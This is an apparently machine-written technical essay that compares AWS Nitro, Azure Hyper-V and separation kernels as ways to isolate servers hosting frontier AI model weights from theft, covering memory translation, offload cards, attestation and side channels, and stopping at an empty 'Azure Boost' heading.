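# AWS Nitro and Other Cloud Hypervisors Compared with Separation Kernels for Hosting Frontier Model Weights

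## Hypervisors, separation kernels and the theft of model weights

A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google use hypervisors to rent parts of a server to customers who have no reason to trust one another. A separation kernel is designed to provide the same isolation with far less software. Its only job is to divide a machine into isolated compartments, called partitions, and allow only the information flows between them that the system's designer has declared. Separation kernels come from defence and avionics, and some have formal certificates or mathematical proofs of correctness.

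Cloud hypervisors have become somewhat more like separation kernels. AWS's Nitro System, for example, moves much of a hypervisor's work from the main processor to dedicated hardware. AI developers run very valuable models on cloud servers, and a thief who copies a model's weights (its learned parameters) can run it too. The question is whether a design like Nitro already isolates well enough for the most capable models, or whether they need the kind of evidence used to show that a separation kernel isolates properly.

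The mechanisms described here apply to ordinary server processors. Accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that do an AI model's arithmetic) attach to the server as devices with their own memory and firmware, so evidence about the processor's hypervisor does not automatically extend to them.

### How a hypervisor divides a server

Modern operating systems rely on privilege levels in the processor. On Intel and AMD chips, the kernel runs in "ring 0", where it can change memory maps and control devices, and applications run in ring 3, where they cannot. Virtualisation needs a level above ring 0, because each virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel written to run in ring 0. These processors therefore have two domains, each with its own rings. *x86-64 VMM for seL4*, a security analysis by Neutrality and Trustworthy Systems for a hypervisor project, explains that the most privileged software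 runs in ring 0 of the "root" domain, while a guest's kernel runs in ring 0 of the "non-root" domain. Most guest instructions run directly on the processor. When a guest attempts a sensitive one, the processor suspends the guest and passes control to the hypervisor, which handles the request and resumes the guest. Arm processors have an equivalent hypervisor mode.

Hypervisors isolate guests' memory by adding a second step of address translation. A guest's own page tables translate the address v that a program uses into g = S1(v), which the guest treats as a physical address. The processor then translates g into the real physical address p = S2(g), using tables that the hypervisor controls. This second step is called stage-2 translation, and Intel calls its tables Extended Page Tables. Two guests can both use g = 4096 and reach different pages of real memory, and a guest cannot address a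 page that its stage-2 tables leave out. Isolating memory therefore means ensuring that no real page appears in the stage-2 tables of two guests unless they are meant to share it. The hypervisor has to maintain this condition as guests start, grow and stop, and it has to wipe each page before giving it to another guest.

Devices can bypass the processor's memory maps. A network card or an accelerator uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory, so a guest that controls one could use it to overwrite the hypervisor. The IOMMU prevents this by applying a separate set of maps that limit the memory each device can reach. Neutrality and Trustworthy Systems call its presence critical to the security of the system, and their analysis assumes that the kernel has configured it correctly.

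Stage-2 translation and the IOMMU do not cover everything that guests share. Guests may use the same caches and other internal parts of a processor, and one guest can sometimes infer another's data from timing. The analysis excludes such hardware flaws and timing channels.

### The management machine and the trusted computing base

A virtualized server also needs software to create guests, connect them to disks and networks, and let administrators control the server. Xen, the open-source hypervisor on which AWS built its early cloud, traditionally leaves these jobs to a privileged virtual machine called Dom0. Dom0 usually runs Linux, holds the device drivers, and handles the other guests' storage and network requests. Microsoft's Hyper-V has a similar virtual machine called the parent partition. KVM is instead part of the Linux kernel. *seL4 Microkernel for virtualization use-cases* (2022)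 explains that the host treats each KVM guest as an ordinary process, while a program such as QEMU emulates the guest's devices.

To start a guest, Dom0 must load an operating system into that guest's memory, so Xen has traditionally allowed Dom0 to map the memory of other guests. An attacker who takes over Dom0, or an administrator who logs in to it, can use the same ability to read a customer's data. According to the Xen wiki's *Dom0 Disaggregation*, Xen's designers originally meant to split Dom0 into several service domains, but it has traditionally been a monolithic privileged machine and is seldom split in practice. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* reports that AWS server types from 2017 onward have no Dom0, because separate cards do its work.

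The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for isolation to hold. In a conventional design, it includes the hypervisor, Dom0's kernel, its drivers, its administrative tools and the server's firmware. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) counted about 67,000 lines of source code in an Arm build of Xen, against 9,900 in Jailhouse and 8,400 in Bao. Jailhouse and Bao are hypervisors for embedded systems, and both fix the division of the machine in advance. The Xen figure covers only the hypervisor, not the Linux system in Dom0. Neutrality and Trustworthy Systems drew the boundary more widely and put the trusted computing bases of Xen and KVM at hundreds of thousands of lines, and that of the seL4 microkernel at about 10,000.

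Line counts are a crude measure of security, since a short program can contain a fatal mistake and reviewers may have spent years checking a long one. But they give some indication of how many mistakes to expect and whether a full review or proof is feasible. In *Protecting Cloud Virtual Machines from Commodity Hypervisor and Host Operating System Exploits*, Li, Koh and Nieh (2019) observe that large hypervisor codebases contain many vulnerabilities, and restructure an existing hypervisor so that less of it needs to be trusted.

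How far a failure spreads also matters. In the seL4 design that Neutrality and Trustworthy Systems analyse, each guest has its own copy of the software that emulates its devices, which runs outside the kernel. A guest that breaks into its copy gains no power over the other guests, though every copy has the same bugs. In a classic Xen system, the guests share one Dom0.

### Rushby's proposal of 1981

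The separation kernel began as an answer to a trusted computing base that kept growing. Around 1980, designers of secure military computers hoped to rely on a "security kernel", a small core that would enforce one policy over the whole machine, typically that secret information must never flow to a less secret place. John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) argued that real systems kept needing exceptions to this policy, and gave the printer spooler as an example. To print everybody's files, the spooler must run at the highest classification. The kernel's rules then prevent it from deleting a file of lower classification after printing it, because deletion counts as a downward flow. Designers therefore declared the spooler a "trusted process" and exempted it from the rules. With enough exemptions, the kernel alone could no longer guarantee that the system was secure,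 and nobody had clearly stated what should be proved about the exempt programs.

Rushby suggested starting from a system of separate boxes joined by wires. One of his examples is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" box handles readable data from the computer, and a "black" box handles the network. Red sends user data to black through an encryption unit. Because the two must also exchange packet headers, a second wire bypasses the encryption, and a small "censor" on that wire checks that only legitimate headers pass. Red's software may be too large to verify, but only the censor's software needs to be verified, because red can reach the network only through the encryption unit or the censor.

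Separate machines cost money, so Rushby's kernel recreates them on one processor. To each component, which he called a regime, the shared machine should be indistinguishable from a private one connected to the others by known lines. Components such as the censor contain the rules about secrecy levels and who may read what. The kernel contains no such rules and only guarantees that no path bypasses those components.

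Wherever two regimes communicate through a shared object X, Rushby "cuts the wires" by replacing it with X1 for one regime and X2 for the other. If the regimes are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. He conceded that some readers might find this indirect argument specious because it proves a property of an altered system, but replied that one can fully understand the consequences of renaming a few objects.

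Isolation itself takes six conditions. Write RED(x) for the part of the machine's state x that the red regime can see, BLACK(x) for black's part, and COP for an operation that the real machine performs on red's behalf. The first two conditions are:

- RED(COP(x)) = REDOP(RED(x)), where REDOP is the operation that red's imaginary private machine would have performed. Red sees exactly what it would see if it were alone.
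- BLACK(COP(x)) = BLACK(x). Black sees no change while red is running.

The other four extend the idea to devices and interrupts. A red device may change red's view only in ways that depend on that view and the device's own activity, and another regime's device must not change it at all. Red's outputs and its next operation must also depend only on red's view. None of the six covers elapsed time, so a kernel could satisfy them all and still leak information to one regime through how long another keeps the processor.

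An early kernel of this type, the Secure User Environment, ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory, including data. Its builders at a British government laboratory kept it small by restricting what it could do. They gave each regime a fixed block of memory and permanently assigned devices, and let it run until it yielded. They also banned DMA, decades before servers had an IOMMU to contain it. A cloud provider could accept almost none of these restrictions.

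### Where separation kernels, microkernels and hypervisors overlap

A microkernel is a small general-purpose kernel that provides basic mechanisms such as memory spaces, threads and messages, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Those programs may start and stop, and may pass rights to one another, while the system runs. A separation kernel has a narrower purpose, which is to enforce a declared set of partitions and the information flows allowed between them. A statically configured microkernel works as a separation kernel. In a typical seL4 system, the first program hands out access rights from a fixed configuration file at start-up, and the kernel then enforces that division.

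Unlike a separation kernel, a hypervisor has to make each compartment enough like a real computer to run Linux or Windows. Rushby thought his separation kernel "obviously very similar" to a hypervisor, but named two differences. A separation kernel need not give its partitions copies of the underlying hardware, and it must provide controlled channels between some of them. Products such as Jailhouse and Bao have features of both, since they run whole guest operating systems in partitions fixed in advance.

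The larger difference between a separation kernel and a cloud hypervisor is who makes the decisions. A cloud must decide throughout the day where each new guest goes, how much memory it gets and when it runs. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* places those decisions outside a separation kernel, which only enforces isolation. AWS has applied the idea in its newest servers through a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. Moving decisions out of the kernel makes it simpler, but they still have to be right, because even a perfect kernel will maintain a channel that was carelessly declared in its configuration. Rushby foresaw a related complaint, that specifying how all the trusted components interact is a formidable task. He replied that conventional systems contain the same interactions but hide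 them.

### What a thief gains from one copy

Frontier weights are the learned parameters of the most capable AI models, stored as very large arrays of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats them as the product of everything that went into a model, including computing power, data and research. A rival needs all of these to build the model independently, but a thief with a copy of the weights needs only a description of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that a competitor could fine-tune or serve the stolen model at negligible marginal cost. After a theft, the owner has no way to recall the file, whereas a stolen password can be changed.

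The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that the checkpoints used to recover a long training run from a crash are also portable copies of the model.

Weights have some features that help the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with research know-how, which spreads through conversations and documents. Weights are also large. RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, enough to make an unauthorised transfer easier to notice, though thieves can compress them.

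The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Such leaks provide little evidence of how strong any hypervisor is, so the case for stronger isolation rests mostly on what attackers can do to other systems.

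### Four attackers

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, among them stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-in. Most of them never involve crossing from one virtual machine to another. What a server design can do depends heavily on where the attacker starts:

- Another customer on the same server controls a guest of their own, including its kernel, and tries to reach a neighbour's data.
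- The provider's staff run the service. Their operator access covers any means of reaching a customer's data or logging in to the server that holds it.
- An intruder inside the AI lab's own virtual machine has broken into the software that serves or trains the model.
- A person with physical access can open the server, attach equipment to it or carry parts away.

Isolation between virtual machines directly protects against attacks by other customers on the same server. Stage-2 translation, the IOMMU and a small trusted computing base all help keep each customer inside their own guest. A lab that rents whole servers shares them with no other customers, so it gains much less from a better hypervisor.

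The same mechanisms protect against the provider's staff only if the staff cannot override them. Even a flawless hypervisor offers little protection when an administrator can log in to Dom0 and read a guest's memory. A provider can remove such access from the design. It can also offer confidential computing. An Anthropic paper on confidential computing for AI models defines it as protecting data in use inside a hardware-based "trusted execution environment" that can use a signed measurement to attest to the software it is running. This shifts trust to other parts of the system but does not remove the need for it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised.

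Isolation between guests helps least against an intruder who is already inside the lab's own virtual machine. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has taken over the model server, can read the unencrypted weights, and only has to send them out over the network. The hypervisor would not block this, because the weights are in the guest's own memory and the guest is supposed to have a network connection. A lab employee who misuses a legitimate login is in much the same position.

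Partitioning can still help if the lab draws boundaries inside its own system, much as Rushby did between red and black. The software that holds the weights would sit in one compartment and the network-facing software in another, joined by a narrow, checked channel. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft aimed at stopping the most capable state attackers, proposes "weight enclaves" with a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines strict partitioning with one-way data links. Either a separation kernel or a cloud hypervisor could enforce part of this division, but the lab has to design it, since a provider's default separation between customers does not divide the lab's own system.

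Hypervisors and separation kernels both assume that the hardware works as its manual describes, but an attacker with physical access can make that assumption false. Neutrality and Trustworthy Systems exclude tampering and probing from their analysis, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI accelerators also exclude physical attacks. In their draft, they turn instead to guarded entrances, shielded racks and tamper protection for the accelerator's own cores and memory.

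## How AWS describes the Nitro design

*The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) is the most detailed public account of Nitro. It describes the hardware and software beneath every server type that AWS's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) has launched since the beginning of 2018. EC2 rents out machines, which AWS calls instances. Most instances are virtual machines, but the "bare metal" types are whole servers with no AWS hypervisor. Because AWS is describing its own system, the paper is good evidence of what AWS meant to build but weaker evidence that the running code does it. The paper deals almost entirely with ordinary server processors and mentions accelerators only briefly.

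### How AWS took Dom0 apart

Running Dom0 was expensive as well as risky. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System*, a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, puts the cost of the hypervisor and its management software at up to 30% of an instance's resources. AWS began designing a replacement in 2012 and moved Dom0's jobs to dedicated hardware one at a time:

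- In 2013, the C3 instance type moved network processing to a separate card.
- In 2014, the C4 type did the same for Elastic Block Store (EBS), AWS's service for disks that servers reach over the network.
- Local disks came next, on one large X1 instance in 2016 and on the I3 type in 2017, according to Gregg (2017), in *AWS EC2 Virtualization 2017*, a history by a Netflix engineer who tested the machines.
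- In November 2017, the C5 type moved the remaining device work and the control software, and a new hypervisor replaced Xen.

Most of these steps relied on single-root I/O virtualisation (SR-IOV). An SR-IOV device presents itself as many "virtual functions", and the hypervisor assigns each one to a single guest. The guest then exchanges data with the device directly, so Dom0 doesn't have to copy it, but this makes the IOMMU essential.

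Once the cards had taken over the control software, Xen had little left to do, according to an account of the project by Cadence, a chip-design company. Dom0's functions still exist as firmware on the cards, and that firmware is part of the trusted computing base, as Dom0's code was. However, it now runs on separate processors with little else on them.

### The Nitro Cards

A Nitro Card is a small computer with its own AWS-designed chip and firmware. It shares an enclosure and a power supply with the server's main board and connects to it over PCIe, the standard bus for attaching devices. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, a chapter of the 2024 document, everything that communicates beyond the main board runs on these cards, while customers' code runs on the main board.

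James Hamilton, an AWS engineer, explains that one Nitro card handles customers' private networks by wrapping and unwrapping their packets, applying their firewall rules and routing the traffic. Other cards present EBS volumes and local disks to a guest as if they were ordinary solid-state drives. The cards also encrypt disks and network traffic, and hold the plaintext keys only in their own volatile memory, where AWS says neither its staff nor code on the main processor can reach them. For local disks, AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* adds that the hardware generates a separate key for each customer and volume, and destroys it when the instance stops. A stolen disk therefore contains only encrypted data.

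One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the others. It is the only gateway between the server and EC2's control plane, the services that decide where instances run and send the commands to start and stop them. The Controller authenticates each command, checks that the service sending it has permission, and logs it. Because the Controller reads messages from a network, a parsing bug could give an attacker control of the server. AWS reports a proof that the parser has no memory-safety errors for any network input and any configuration file. The proof does not show that the Controller always makes the right decision about a well-formed command.

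The layout resembles Rushby's boxes joined by wires, except that AWS adds physical machines instead of recreating them in software. This lets AWS rent out every core of the main processor. The separation is incomplete because the cards still read and write guests' memory by DMA, so it can be no stronger than the controls on the PCIe connection.

### The Security Chip and the boot sequence

The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and places it under the Controller's authority. When a server starts, its parts act in a fixed order:

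1. The Nitro Controller starts from code that its manufacturer fixed in the chip. This code measures the next piece of firmware, meaning that it computes a cryptographic hash of it, and verifies the result before going on.
2. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that protects measurements and keys, guards the keys needed to continue. If the firmware is unchanged, the Controller can decrypt the rest of its data. If anything has changed, the data stays encrypted and the server immediately goes out of service, so it never hosts a customer.
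3. The Security Chip meanwhile holds the main processors in reset. It does the same to the baseboard management controller, a small processor for remote administration, on servers that have one. The Nitro Controller checks the firmware of both.
4. When these checks succeed, the Security Chip releases the processors, and they start from the firmware that the Controller has just validated.
5. If the server is to run virtual machines, the Controller presents the Nitro Hypervisor to the main board as a read-only drive, and the processors boot from it.

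AWS warns that a bare-metal instance may take 20 minutes or more to become reachable because the server verifies its hardware and firmware as it boots.

After start-up, the Security Chip intercepts attempts to write to the main board's permanent storage, including its firmware. This matters most on bare-metal servers, where the customer fully controls the processor and could otherwise leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. According to Hamilton, the main processor cannot change any firmware, and updates come only from AWS through the Nitro System. On servers with a hypervisor, the chip is a second layer of protection.

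The descriptions leave two details unclear. The first is how far the Security Chip protects firmware inside an accelerator, since Hamilton says it covers the firmware of all input and output devices, while AWS's chapter mentions only the main board and the Nitro Cards. The second is the location of the hardware root of trust, the part whose correctness everything else depends on. AWS's chapter places it in the Nitro Controller, while Hamilton and Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a set of conference slides by an AWS vice president, place it in the Security Chip. This difference may only be loose wording, but an assessor would need to know which is correct. If the chapter is correct, the Controller is the most valuable target in the server, since it stores the hypervisor, checks the firmware and controls when the processors may start.

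### What remains in the hypervisor

Because the cards do so much, the Nitro Hypervisor has few duties. The table compares a classic Xen server with a Nitro server.

| Job | Classic Xen server | Nitro server |
|---|---|---|
| Divide processors and memory among guests | Xen | Nitro Hypervisor |
| Connect guests to networks and disks | Dom0 | Nitro Cards |
| Receive management commands | Dom0 | Nitro Controller, which passes some to the hypervisor |
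| Protect firmware from guests | Xen | Nitro Security Chip, with the hypervisor as a second layer |
| Let an administrator log in | Dom0 | No component |

In reply to a reader's question, Hamilton described the Nitro Hypervisor as a minimised and modified Linux kernel that includes KVM. Gregg notes that it leaves out QEMU, KVM's usual device emulator. AWS also removed the networking stack, general-purpose file systems, peripheral device drivers and any kind of shell. The hypervisor still divides processors and memory, assigns virtual functions, GPUs and other accelerators to guests, collects metrics and handles hardware errors.

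AWS argues that these removals eliminate whole classes of bugs, such as those that allow attacks over the network or through drivers. An attacker who did break into the hypervisor would find no shell, file system or network connection to use. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't cover the remaining code, which isolation depends on most. That code maintains the stage-2 tables and handles the sensitive instructions that guests attempt, and a mistake in it could expose another guest's memory even without a shell or a network. AWS calls the hypervisor small and relatively simple but gives no line count, so its size can't be compared directly with seL4's roughly 10,000 lines.

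The reduced design does not seem to slow instances down much. Gregg found the overhead of the first Nitro instances hard to measure and often below 1%.

AWS can replace the entire hypervisor while guests keep running, and it calls the effect on them nearly imperceptible. It can also update each Nitro Card separately, using signed software. A provider that can patch without interrupting customers has less reason to delay a security fix. But the software keeps changing, so an assessment of one version gradually loses its value. Separation kernels in aircraft can be harder to update, because a certificate covers a particular version and each change may require more certification work.

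### Attaching an encrypted volume

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* traces what happens in the system when a customer attaches an encrypted EBS volume to a running instance. A "data key" encrypts the volume's contents. AWS stores that key beside the volume, but only in encrypted form, and the key that can decrypt it never leaves the AWS Key Management Service (KMS).

1. **The request.** The customer sends an AttachVolume command. The control plane checks the customer's identity and permission to give the command. At this point the data key is still encrypted.
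2. **The device.** The control plane calls the Nitro Controller, which accepts only authenticated and authorised commands. The EBS card sets aside a virtual function for the volume. The control plane also supplies the volume's network location and the encrypted data key.
3. **The decryption.** The encrypted data key goes to KMS, which checks that the same customer also has permission to decrypt with the relevant KMS key, and has authorised this recently. KMS then decrypts the data key inside its own systems.
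4. **The delivery.** KMS encrypts the data key again, this time with a public key that identifies one particular server. It sends the result to that server's Nitro Controller over an encrypted connection, so the key travels under two layers of encryption.
5. **The card.** The Nitro Card on that server holds the matching private key and recovers the data key, which it keeps in its volatile memory while the volume remains attached.
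6. **The guest.** The Nitro Controller sends the hypervisor a command to assign the virtual function to the right instance. The hypervisor then signals to the guest that a new disk has appeared. It handles no key at any stage.
7. **Normal use.** The guest reads and writes ordinary data. The card encrypts every block before it leaves for the storage service.

On a bare-metal server, the card signals the new disk to the customer's operating system directly, and step 6 needs no hypervisor.

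The example shows how the design limits what an attacker can learn from each part. Someone who broke into the storage service would find only encrypted blocks, and someone who broke into the hypervisor would not find the volume's key. But a hypervisor failure would still expose an AI lab's weights once a guest had loaded them, because they are in the guest's memory in readable form.

Step 4 also depends on the EBS control plane, which gives KMS the public key of the destination. In its account of the example, AWS does not explain how KMS confirms that the key belongs to a genuine Nitro server. A customer who relies on this process trusts the control plane to identify the right machine. A lab can reduce that dependence by encrypting files inside the guest before they reach the card, which AWS also mentions as an option.

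According to AWS, if a customer disables the KMS key for an attached volume, the volume keeps working because the Nitro card already has the data key. The card loses the data key only when the volume is detached, and the customer cannot then reattach the volume until the KMS key is usable. A lab that suspects an intruder would therefore have to detach the volume or stop the instance as well as disable the key.

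### Passive communication

AWS's *Passive communications design* restricts which parts of a Nitro server can initiate communication. The hypervisor waits for commands from the Nitro Controller on a private PCIe channel and never initiates contact itself. The Controller likewise waits for commands from the EC2 control plane. The control plane also regularly collects logs and performance figures, which the Controller never sends unprompted.

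The rule makes some intrusions easier to notice. In an ordinary data centre, servers open outgoing connections all the time, so a malicious one can be hard to spot. If a Nitro Hypervisor tried to open a connection to a card, the only innocent explanation would be a bug. AWS says its systems are designed to block such attempts and alert staff. It considers detection "highly likely" but offers no test results to support that estimate.

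The passive communication rule applies only to the systems that AWS operates. Customers' instances can still open network connections freely, so the rule does not hinder an intruder inside a lab's own virtual machine.

### What AWS staff can do

AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro server, read an instance's memory, or read customer data on encrypted disks. Staff who maintain a server must use a limited set of administrative commands. The system authenticates, authorises and logs each command, and AWS says that none of the commands gives access to customer data. This removes the Dom0 login, the most obvious way for the provider's staff to reach that data.

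The claim is more believable because the restriction makes faults harder to debug. When a subtle fault appears on a production server, AWS engineers cannot examine it there and have to reproduce it with the customer's help on separate debugging hardware. A company that kept a hidden login for emergencies would have less need to do this.

AWS staff can still influence the servers, because AWS engineers write the firmware and the hypervisor, and AWS signs and distributes the updates. A malicious change that got through this process would run with full authority, without anyone logging in. The claim that operators have no access therefore depends on how AWS reviews and signs code, as well as on the absence of a shell.

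AWS relies mainly on building security to protect against staff with physical access. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* lists guards, cameras, at least two rounds of two-factor authentication to reach the data-centre floor, and audited entry logs. AWS also keeps storage devices under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. Wilson's slides attribute protection against physical attacks to the Security Chip but don't describe a mechanism.

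### How instances share cores and caches

Rushby's conditions and the seL4 analysis left out timing channels, but a public cloud provider has to address them because any customer may run code designed to exploit them. According to its document *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, AWS mostly avoids sharing the parts of a processor that leak information.

On most instance types, which AWS calls fixed-performance instances, the hypervisor gives each instance whole processor cores and its own memory for as long as it stays on the server. A c5.4xlarge, for example, gets eight cores, each running two threads, and 32 GiB of memory. No other customer's code runs on those cores. The hypervisor never merges identical memory pages from two instances to save space, as some hypervisors do. Level 1 and Level 2 caches normally belong to a single core, so instances do not share them. Most known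 attacks of this kind relied on two programs sharing a core.

The policy has three exceptions:

- Some sizes of instance share the last-level cache, usually Level 3, with their neighbours. Customers can avoid this by choosing a size that fills a whole section of the processor. On a typical Intel server with two processors, half of the largest size is enough.
- On the older A1 type, the Level 2 cache is the last-level cache, and instances share it.
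- "Burstable" types such as T3, T3a and T4g are cheaper because AWS promises more processor time and memory than the server has. Two of these instances may use the same core in turn, though never simultaneously, and the hypervisor clears the first one's traces before the second one runs. Physical memory may also pass from one instance to another.

In the same document, AWS says that instances can "never" share Level 1 or Level 2 caches, but the A1 exception contradicts this. The detailed rules are more reliable than the general statement.

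The Nitro Hypervisor also keeps customers' memory out of its own address space. Many hypervisors include all of the server's memory in theirs, where a processor flaw may let a guest read it indirectly. AWS says this difference makes Nitro naturally immune to L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw that forced extensive changes to some other hypervisors.

A lab hosting frontier weights would have no reason to use burstable instances, and could pay for Dedicated Hosts, which are servers not shared with other customers. The policy covers processor cores, caches and main memory, but has no rule about the memory inside an accelerator.

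### Nitro Enclaves

Everything described so far separates one customer from another or from AWS. Nitro Enclaves, which AWS introduced in 2020, instead let a customer divide a single instance. The customer gives up some of the instance's cores and memory, and the hypervisor uses them to create a second virtual machine, called the enclave. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* page explains that an enclave has its own kernel, no permanent storage, and only one connection, a local channel to the parent instance that created it.

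An administrator of the parent instance, or an intruder who has taken it over, cannot read the enclave's memory. This gives a lab a version of Rushby's red and black compartments. The lab still has to decide what may cross the channel between them, because isolation does not protect secrets that the enclave's own program sends out on request.

Enclaves also support attestation, which lets an outside service check what an enclave contains before trusting it. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements. Three are hashes of the enclave's image file, its kernel and start-up files, and its applications. The others identify the certificate that signed the image, the parent instance, and the parent's assigned role in AWS's permission system.

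Suppose that a lab has encrypted a file of weights and wants only an approved program to open it. The lab encrypts the file's key with KMS and writes a policy naming the measurements that it accepts. The release then works as follows:

1. The enclave creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It requests an attestation document that includes the public key, using a device called the Nitro Security Module.
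2. The Nitro Hypervisor produces the document with the enclave's measurements. The signature on it leads back to a root certificate that AWS publishes.
3. The enclave sends the document to KMS along with the encrypted file key.
4. KMS compares the measurements with the lab's policy. If they do not match, it refuses.
5. If they match, KMS decrypts the file key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key. The parent passes the reply along but cannot read it, because only the enclave has the private key.

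An enclave that starts in debug mode reports zeros for its measurements, so it cannot pass as the approved version. The lab also has to write the key policy carefully, because AWS explains that the default policy gives the account that owns the key full access to it without requiring attestation.

A customer can use its own key service instead of KMS, and AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes how such a service should check the signature. The customer would still depend on AWS for the hypervisor that takes the measurements and the authority that signs them.

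The kernel documentation describes an enclave's processors and memory but mentions no accelerator. Such an enclave is better suited to a program that guards keys or checks requests than to a frontier model.

### Attestation for whole instances

Until AWS (2025) announced EC2 instance attestation, attestation was available for enclaves but not for ordinary instances. A lab could configure an instance to shut out the lab's own administrators but could not prove that it had done so. With instance attestation, the customer builds a special machine image and records its reference measurements. When an instance starts from that image, NitroTPM, a virtual form of the Trusted Platform Module, supplies measurements to compare with the reference. KMS can then release keys only to instances whose measurements match, as it does for enclaves.

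This is more useful for large workloads because the approved software can occupy the whole instance. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing all interactive access, making storage read-only, and blocking unwanted network traffic with a firewall inside the instance. An employee with a stolen or misused login would then lose the easiest way to reach the weights. Wilson's slides present these images as part of AWS's protection for AI workloads.

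A matching measurement identifies the approved software, but no configuration of attestation can rule out bugs in that software. An attacker who exploits a bug after the instance has started can act from inside a machine that passed every check. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* therefore leaves customers responsible for what they put in the image.

The six enclave measurements also describe the customer's software, not AWS's Nitro Hypervisor or the firmware on the cards. A customer can therefore rely on a valid document to show what is running in the enclave only if the hypervisor reporting it is sound.

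### How far a customer can rely on these documents

Part of AWS's description is also a contractual commitment. In its Service Terms, last updated in May 2026, AWS states that "there are no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read or copy customers' content on Nitro instances. The commitment also covers encrypted EBS volumes attached to those instances, but it does not mention unencrypted ones. For AWS equipment installed at a customer's own site, the terms exclude any commitment that depends on AWS controlling physical access. Because a false statement in a contract can have legal consequences, AWS has a stronger reason to be accurate there than on a marketing page. However, compensation would be a poor remedy for a lab whose weights were stolen, because the stolen copies could not be recalled.

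Specific statements in the technical documents, such as the exceptions for shared caches or the inability to debug production servers, are useful because they disclose limits and give outsiders something to test. Broad statements are less reliable. For example, All Things Distributed asserts that formal verification "proves the Nitro System has no bugs", but the 2024 document reports much narrower work, on the Controller's start-up code and its message parser, and nothing in it justifies that claim.

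Even an accurate design document cannot show that the deployed code follows the design. The hypervisor could have a mistake in its stage-2 tables even if its purpose is described accurately. Wilson makes a similar point in his slides, calling claims without assurance "veneer security". As assurance, he cites a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group, which did not evaluate the hypervisor or the firmware. He also cites the machine-checked proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which are about the code itself.

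## How Microsoft, Google and other providers divide the same work

Microsoft and Google have also moved networking and storage work from the main processor to dedicated hardware. But Microsoft still runs a reduced version of Windows alongside its customers' virtual machines. Google's main security document describes the company's chips in detail but hardly mentions the hypervisor.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Microsoft and Google themselves, and most of it covers ordinary server processors. The example machine types on Google Cloud's *Titanium* page have no GPUs. A Microsoft list of virtual machines that use Azure Boost, the company's offload system, includes dozens of CPU-only families and one with GPUs, but it stops at the sixth generation of machines. In *Powering Modern Cloud Workloads with Azure Boost*, Uritsky (2025) has since announced faster Boost networking for AI virtual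 machines too.

### Hyper-V and the Windows host

An Azure server runs the Hyper-V hypervisor and one privileged virtual machine, called the parent or root partition, which contains the host operating system. According to Microsoft's *Hypervisor security on the Azure fleet*, the host operating system has direct access to every physical device and gives the guests virtual devices. To read a disk, a guest traditionally sends a request through a shared-memory channel called VMBus, and a program in the host operating system performs the read on the real disk, much as Dom0 does on a Xen server.

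Azure's host operating system is an edition of Windows called Cloud Host. According to *Azure Host OS*, a post by a Microsoft engineer (Pulapaka, 2023), Microsoft started with the base components common to all Windows editions and added only the few dozen files that Azure needed. The image takes up 280 MB, compared with about 3.6 GB for a typical business PC. It has no graphical desktop, but it has a command shell, file systems and networking, all of which AWS removed from the Nitro Hypervisor.

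Microsoft tries to make the remaining code hard to exploit. Its *Azure guidance for secure isolation* says that the host's "worker process" for a virtual machine cannot start other programs, load code that Microsoft has not signed, or generate new code as it runs. These limits give an attacker who finds a bug in the worker process fewer ways to use it. The virtual network switch uses a formally proven parser, as the Nitro Controller does for its messages. But the host still contains much more code that could have bugs.

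The same guidance describes what happens when a customer sends a command to stop a virtual machine. Azure checks the customer's identity and permissions, then passes the command to a fabric controller, a service that manages many servers from outside them. The controller opens an encrypted connection to a "fabric agent" in the server's host operating system, and each side proves its identity to the other. The agent checks the command again and passes it to the hypervisor, which stops the machine. The fabric agent runs on the same main processor as customers' code, whereas a Nitro server receives such commands on a separate card.

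Azure has a rule similar to AWS's passive communication. Microsoft says that the agent can reply to the fabric controller but cannot start a connection to it, and that the controller treats every reply as untrusted.

### Azure Boost

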